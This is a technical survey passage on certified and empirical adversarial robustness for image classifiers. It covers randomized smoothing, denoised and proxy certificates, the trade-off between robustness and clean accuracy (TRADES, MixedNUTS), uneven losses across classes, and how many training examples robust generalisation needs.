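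Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, however, the same factor of √d applies to noise of any shape. Let s be the root-mean-square size of the noise on each pixel value. Each pattern of plus and minus signs, one per value, gives a signed total of the noise. The squares of these totals average ds² over all patterns, so for at least one pattern the total has a typical size of at most s√d. An opponent who shifts every value by r along that pattern moves the total by rd. Suppose the base classifier looks only at whether the total has moved by more than rd/2. Unless s is comparable to r√d, it assigns almost all noisy inputs to one class before the shift and to another after it.

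Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from zero, implies that a rule certifying every base classifier with p_A of at least 0.9 needs s to be at least 0.158r√d. This minimum is 0.27 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.96 for ImageNet at 4/255, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Gaussian noise needs more, about 1.36 for CIFAR-10.

Higher resolution allows a larger certified ℓ2 radius but not a larger ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. If an image is four times as wide and high, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and it stays the same because √d is also four times as large.

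### Worst-case training of the smoothed classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with Gaussian noise added. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added an inner maximisation aimed at the smoothed classifier. With F_y as the probability that the network gives to the true class, their attack looks for the change within an ℓ2 ball that maximises

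$$-\log\ \mathbb E_{\eta}\big[F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

An attack on the smoothed classifier has to average the true class's probability over the noise draws before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are only two draws. One change to the input gives the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another gives it 0.3 both times. The average probability is 0.455 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, so the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier. If the attack averages the two losses instead, the first change scores 2.36 and the second 1.20, so the attack wrongly picks the first. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses and found it ineffective.

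For each training image, Salman and colleagues draw between one and eight noise vectors, run PGD on the average probability over those draws, and train f on the resulting image with the same noise added. On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of f alone gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it doesn't prepare f for the noise. The training is still a heuristic, since PGD can miss the worst change, but the certificate remains valid because it depends only on the votes taken after training.

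These networks' ℓ2 certificates also apply to ℓ∞ perturbations, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.75 is just large enough to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. At that ℓ2 radius, the networks certify 24% of CIFAR-10 images, or 25% with pre-training on other data. Plain interval training certifies about 35% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Pretrained denoisers

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by placing a specially trained denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The method matches σ to one of the noise levels used in the diffusion model's training, rescales the noisy image accordingly, denoises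 it in a single pass and classifies the result.

Image generators normally denoise in hundreds of small steps, which gives sharper pictures. But each step adds new noise, and the model fills in details that may belong to a different object. A single pass gives a blurry image that is usually more faithful to the original. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, a standard classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of those cleaned by a diffusion model trained on the full range.

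Results from Carlini and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images show that the noise level limits both accuracy and radius. The columns after "Clean" give certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

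The zeros arise because 10,000 noisy copies per image cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. The small sample probably also lowers the 13.1% figure. Certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 allows at most three of 10,000 copies to disagree, compared with about 100 of 100,000. Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak results at large radii to false details that the diffusion model adds, but the smaller sample must account for some of the shortfall.

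Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address the denoiser's errors. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They fine-tune the classifier with another min-max problem, in which the inner search adjusts the noise itself. The search starts from a random draw and usually takes one signed gradient step towards noise that the denoiser removes badly and that makes the classifier fail.

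### Certified accuracy by radius

Published comparisons take the best noise level for each radius, so most rows of these tables combine the results of several classifiers. For ImageNet:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues | 56 | 37 | 28 | 20 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

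And for CIFAR-10:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results on ImageNet, but they tested only 100 images, so each figure has a sampling error of up to about ten points either way. Their lead at a radius of 0.5 is well within that error. They have better evidence for an improvement at large radii. When they reran the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method with their own, smaller classifier, it certified 22% at a radius of 3.0, while Hedayatnia and colleagues' method certified 29%. On CIFAR-10 they used 500 images and a much smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues, which may explain their worse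 results at small radii.

Extra data explains only part of the gain from diffusion models. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier was pre-trained on a larger dataset, but a fine-tuned one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

Smoothing certifies far more images in ℓ2 than the deterministic methods do. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certify 54.3%, while LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network, certifies 22.4%. Smoothing is also competitive for small ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2.3/255, so the 65.5% in the table matches the best interval-trained network's 65.08% at 2/255. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is also 12 points higher. However, the interval-trained network is much smaller, and its certificates have no failure probability.

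### The price of each prediction

A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one forward pass, while smoothing needs thousands. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, where they tested only 500 images. Predicting an ImageNet image's class from 100 noisy copies, without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds. Diffusion models make each copy slower to process. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 copies per second on a data-centre GPU, so an image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes and the full test set takes two weeks.

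*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to certify almost ten times faster by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the input. It reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best sampling method in its comparison. I would treat such a large gain with caution, because the theorem needs a true lower bound on p_A, and a linear approximation provides one only if its error is also bounded.

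*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level across inputs, aiming to do well at both small and large radii with one system. It reports only a modest increase in computation over standard smoothing. The standard proof assumes the same σ at x and x + δ, so any such method has to stop the opponent from influencing the choice of noise level.

### Proxy certificates

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues save much more computation by weakening the guarantee. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the model, and approves the answer if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. The owner sets this threshold in advance using 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images. In the main version, the owner runs the full smoothing certificate on each image. Only images that fail the full certificate can be falsely approved, so the owner picks the lowest threshold at which the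 proxy approves few enough of those images.

An ordinary smoothing certificate makes a promise about each image. Whichever image arrives, the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate for it is at most 0.1%. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, which means that it limits an average over images:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{g(\tilde x)\ne g(x)\}\cdot a(\tilde x)\big]\le\alpha$$

Here x is a clean image, x̃ is any version of it that the opponent can make within the radius, and a(x̃) is 1 if the proxy approves the answer and 0 otherwise. The average is over future clean images, the choice of calibration images and the noise. With α = 0.05, the proxy approves an answer flipped by the opponent on at most 5% of inputs on average.

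This guarantee does not cover the reliability of the approval for a particular image. The errors can all fall in one rare class, and the proxy can be wrong on the same image nearly every time. An opponent who can choose which images to submit could therefore concentrate on those, but would gain nothing by doing so against the ordinary certificate. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of images, as it did on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the guarantee would still hold if 17% of the approved answers were wrong. The measured rate of false approvals there was much lower, at 0.26% of all inputs. The guarantee does not hold if future clean images and the calibration images come from different distributions.

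On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, smoothing with 2,000 passes reached 56.1% certified accuracy. The proxy reached 48.5% with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label by vote. The owner can run the full certificate whenever an image fails the proxy check. With this fallback, slightly more images pass than with smoothing alone, but it takes 829 passes on average and has only the marginal guarantee.

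The proxy falls further behind smoothing at larger radii. At 0.5 its certified accuracy was 28.0%, against 47.6% for smoothing, and at 0.75 it certified nothing. This is because the calibration formula allows for the opponent's changes by lowering the 5% limit to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The rule also counts one extra false approval as a precaution, which with 500 calibration images is 0.2%, already above the limit at 0.75. A version that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem. With a diffusion denoiser and a larger classifier, it approved 38.9% of images at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

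## Accuracy on unperturbed inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unperturbed images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks, so a loss of this size can be reason enough not to use adversarial training.

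The loss grows with the radius. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network against PGD at several radii and attacked each version at its own training radius. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.20 | |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
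| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 91.77 | 84.70 |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.38 | 68.69 |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 75.75 | 39.76 |

Newer adversarially trained networks lose much less clean accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network listed for comparison. But the leading network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on far more images. The same resources would probably help an ordinary network too, so the 1.1-point gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

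On ImageNet, the leading network at a radius of 4/255 had 78.62% clean accuracy in May 2026. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made a like-for-like comparison on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad kinds of animal. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured 93.5% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 90.3% after PGD training at the small radius of 0.005.

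### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the loss in accuracy may remain however much data a network is trained on. They prove this for an artificial problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

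A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses the average is far more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

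The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the clean error rate is at most κ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa$$

To see why, let u be the clean error rate on examples whose strong feature is right, and v the rate on examples whose strong feature is wrong. The overall clean error is pu + (1−p)v. When the opponent attacks an example whose strong feature is right, its weak features come to look like those of the other class. The classifier then can't distinguish it from a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. It gives a share 1−v of those clean examples the other class's label, so it classifies only a share v of the attacked examples correctly. By the same reasoning, it classifies only a share u of attacked examples correctly when the strong feature is wrong. Robust accuracy is thus at most pv + (1−p)u, which is largest when u = 0 and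 v = κ/(1−p). Substituting these values gives the bound.

Suppose the strong feature is correct with probability p = 0.95 and the classifier has a clean error of 1%. Even if all the errors fall on the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong, the error rate on those examples, v, is only 20%, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. The bound rises to 76% at a clean error of 4% and to 95% at 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this 95%. The most robust classifier in this problem therefore loses nearly five points of clean accuracy.

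The proof requires p to be below 1 and the radius to be at least 2η. Under those conditions, an attacked input from one class looks just like a natural input from the other, and more data can't help tell them apart.

### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such reversible features in photographs. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the opponent has done its worst:

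$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second, as each weak feature does in the artificial problem.

In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They assigned each training image a different class at random, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and used the class as its new label. For example, an image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless reached good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set. Because the visible content of the training images had almost no connection with their labels, the network must have learned mainly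 from the small perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unmodified images.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took another image chosen at random and altered it by gradient descent until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same last-layer features for both. They then trained a new network normally on the altered images. It was fairly accurate on the original test set, with and without attacks. When they repeated the procedure with features from a normally trained network, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

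This is strong evidence that photographs contain predictive patterns that an opponent can reverse, and that ordinary networks use them. It doesn't show that high accuracy requires these patterns, since the robust features might suffice if a network learned them well enough. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

In a simpler experiment, Tsipras and colleagues showed the trade-off between features directly by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold set by the perturbation radius. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Unlike a linear classifier, however,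 a deep network can combine pixels into better robust features.

### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues deny that the classes in real image datasets overlap as the artificial ones do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images:

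| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Radius of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the radius, which matters because a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change of at most r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so the classifier is accurate and robust up to r. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three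 times the usual radius.

However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In high dimensions, large distances between sampled images are weak evidence that the classes themselves are separate. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for it can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. In a sample of 50,000, the two classes would therefore seem to be more than 4 apart, over sixty times the opponent's radius of 0.06. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in this problem are not truly separated, because Gaussian noise can take any value, but a sample would not show this.

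Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may fail to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In every problem, the sign of one particular feature gives the label, so a learner easily reaches 100% clean accuracy. The robust features also determine the label, but by a rule that differs between problems. Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing.

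Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning from limited data is a large part of the difficulty. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. So the network could be both accurate and robust on the training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these gaps between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

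### How finite data can cause the loss

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that the loss of accuracy can arise even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every training label is right. They argue that this happens because extra training points fix the model's behaviour in some directions and can make it worse in others.

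Their example is linear regression with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many weight vectors fit this point, and the learner picks the shortest, which is (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes the shortest fitting vector to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5.

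The effect on test error depends on how much each input coordinate varies in the data. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero and the first two have variances λ₁ and λ₂, adding the correct extra point changes the average squared error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is an increase whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. Once the training points cover every direction, they determine the true weights, and the extra point no longer increases the error.

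Raghunathan and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were very few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and that the loss appeared only as they added data. The two findings are compatible if the loss first grows and then shrinks with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study that found this pattern for weak adversaries, while strong adversaries caused a loss that persisted even with infinite data.

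Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network trained on the labelled images assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. They prove that this never increases clean error for linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. The unlabelled images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

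Clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%. Rotated and shifted photographs are common in ordinary data, so robustness to them also helps on clean images.

Researchers disagree about which assumptions hold for real images. Tsipras and colleagues assume that no robust feature predicts the label perfectly and that the opponent can make one class look like another. Yang and colleagues deny that the opponent can do this at the usual radii. Raghunathan and colleagues also assume that small perturbations leave the true label recognisable, and they cite human vision as proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on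 some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the non-robust features that networks use.

Much of the accuracy loss measured in 2017 probably came from small networks and limited data, since larger networks trained on more data have recovered most of it. Some of the loss may be unavoidable at 8/255, because the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some changes of that size make an image look like another class. A classifier that still labels an image "horse" after it has been altered to look like a dog risks misclassifying similar images of real dogs.

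### TRADES

Whatever its cause, engineers may want to control how much clean accuracy they give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact split of the robust error:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

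Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate between +1 and −1 in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

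Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term. In the usual version for several classes, where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

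For example, suppose there are two classes. One model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, and another gives it 0.7 and 0.65. At β = 1, their TRADES losses are 0.33 and 0.36, so the first model, which is more confident on the clean image, has the lower loss. At β = 6, the losses are 1.46 and 0.39, so the second model has the lower loss.

The label appears only in the first term, so the second term can also use unlabelled images. But it rewards stability even when the model's prediction on the clean image is wrong, which can entrench the mistake.

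Yang and colleagues trained networks with three values of β. Each pair in the table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 / 0.00 | 93.47 / 7.89 |
| PGD | 83.51 / 43.51 | 90.33 / 82.25 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 / 43.66 | 92.27 / 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 / 46.63 | 90.75 / 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 / 48.58 | 88.92 / 82.13 |

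Robustness and clean accuracy did not always trade off against each other. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 improved both. On Restricted ImageNet, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness. Adding dropout to the CIFAR-10 network at β = 6 raised clean accuracy to 84.69% and robust accuracy to 52.32%.

TRADES is also more robust under AutoAttack, a stronger test, but less accurate on clean images. On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A cruder way to recover clean accuracy is to fill half of each training batch with unperturbed images. At 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues gained 5.2 points of clean accuracy this way and lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy.

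### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the class probabilities. With g(x) for the ordinary network's probabilities and h(x) for the robust network's, the mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

The method relies on the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks can be extremely confident in wrong answers under attack, so Bai and colleagues discard their confidence, giving the class the ordinary network chooses a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

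When the two networks disagree, the robust network's answer is used only if it gives its own class a probability more than (1−α)/α higher than the ordinary network's class. At α = 0.6 this threshold is 0.67. If the robust network misclassifies a clean image, giving the wrong class 0.4 and the true one 0.3, its lead of 0.1 is below the threshold, so the ordinary network's correct answer is used. If an attack fools the ordinary network on another image, but the robust network gives the true class 0.85 and the false one 0.05, its lead of 0.8 is enough to correct the error. With α below one half, the threshold would exceed 1, and the ordinary network's answer would always be used.

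The mixture loses some robustness because an attacker who fools the ordinary network then only has to reduce the robust network's margin below the threshold, not change its answer. Bai and colleagues limit this loss by transforming the robust network's logits with a three-parameter formula that widens the difference between confident and unconfident answers. Neither network needs further training, and the owner can change α at any time, but every prediction requires running both networks.

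On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to it, while comparable single networks on RobustBench have about 93.3% and 71%. On ImageNet, it reached 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy, 2.9 points above and 1.2 points below the leading entry, respectively. These gains imply that part of the loss of clean accuracy in single robust networks is avoidable, because a mixture is also a classifier and any limit set by the data would apply to it too.

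### Recent attempts to reduce the loss

A single network, the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, has since beaten the mixture on CIFAR-10 in their own test, both on clean images and under attack. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is also higher than that of the ordinary network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, although an ordinary network with the same design and data as the transformer might be more accurate still.

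Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyse linear classifiers when the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. They calculate which directions in the data have a higher trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and find some that training can defend without any loss of accuracy. They also find that protecting all directions uniformly works well. These results are exact for their model, but do not cover deep networks.

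Other methods treat training images near the decision boundary differently from the rest. Some give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. Others apply smaller perturbations to them, because forcing the boundary around them can make it needlessly complicated. Researchers still disagree about which is better.

### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across classes. With ten equally common classes, an overall loss of eight points could mean a loss of eight points in every class, or of forty points in two classes and none in the others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produces much larger gaps between easy and difficult classes than ordinary training does, in both clean and robust accuracy.

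*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences in accuracy between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. It attributes these differences partly to the network confusing classes that have similar features. Whether a class depends on robust or non-robust features made little difference, so the explanation for the average loss of accuracy may not explain why some classes lose more than others.

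Giving the weaker classes more weight in the training loss can reduce the differences between classes, but in the same study it lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Raising the accuracy of one important class had a similar drawback. Someone who needs a network to recognise a particular class, such as pedestrians, should therefore check clean and robust accuracy for that class separately, especially if the class is rare in the test set and hardly affects the average.

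## Robustness on new data

An adversarially trained network can fail on attacked test images for two reasons. Training may not have lowered the worst-case loss even on the training images, as happened with the small networks of Mądry and colleagues that assigned every image to the same class. Or the network may withstand attacks on the training images but not on new ones. A larger network often fixes the first problem, but the second can persist at any size.

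On CIFAR-10, the main failure is that robustness on the training set does not carry over to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network against PGD until it fitted the whole training set under attack. The network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. On MNIST, accuracy on attacked test images was around 90%, close to the training figure.

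### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require far more data than ordinary accuracy, even in a very simple problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example with d coordinates is

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z$$

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The learner doesn't know the class mean θ*, which has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The opponent has an ℓ∞ limit of ε, which is at most 1/4.

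The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its n examples and uses the result w as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. One example is also enough for a robust error of at most 1% when the radius ε is very small. At larger radii, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough.

For instance, let d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, with every coordinate of θ* equal to 1 or −1. After one example, the margin on a new input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. But the opponent can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is about 12,100 because w consists mostly of noise, and robust accuracy is about 28%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise, which cuts the opponent's effect to about 5,700 and raises robust accuracy above 99%. If w were equal to θ*, the opponent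 could lower the margin by only 2,500 and the classifier would almost never fail. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the low robust accuracy after one example is due only to a lack of data.

No learning method can avoid this growth with dimension. If θ* is drawn from a standard Gaussian and σ is proportional to d^(1/4), every method has an expected robust error of nearly one half when n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* has no coordinate larger than ε. The opponent can subtract this estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones, which makes the two classes look the same to the learner.

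The bound describes how the number of training examples needed grows with dimension, but its constants matter at realistic sizes. With the noise level and radius scaled as in the example, it rules out robust learning from a single training example only above roughly a million dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and the sign associated with the class is only slightly more likely. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one example, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness,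 but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The extra examples in the Gaussian model don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a learner with just enough labelled examples for ordinary accuracy can label the rest itself. Its guesses are right often enough that averaging over them recovers θ*. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples belongs to the two classes and the rest is noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many examples from those classes.

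### Bounds that cover every distribution

Two results seem to contradict the Gaussian theorem. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, if the family of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one and the guarantee must hold for every data distribution. A number of examples proportional to V/a is then enough for a robust error of a, apart from a term for the confidence level. Here V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The result holds for any perturbation set.

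The results are compatible because the new bounds hold even for the hardest distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues chose one on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d, so the new bound on the number of examples is proportional to d, which is more than the √d required for robustness in the Gaussian model.

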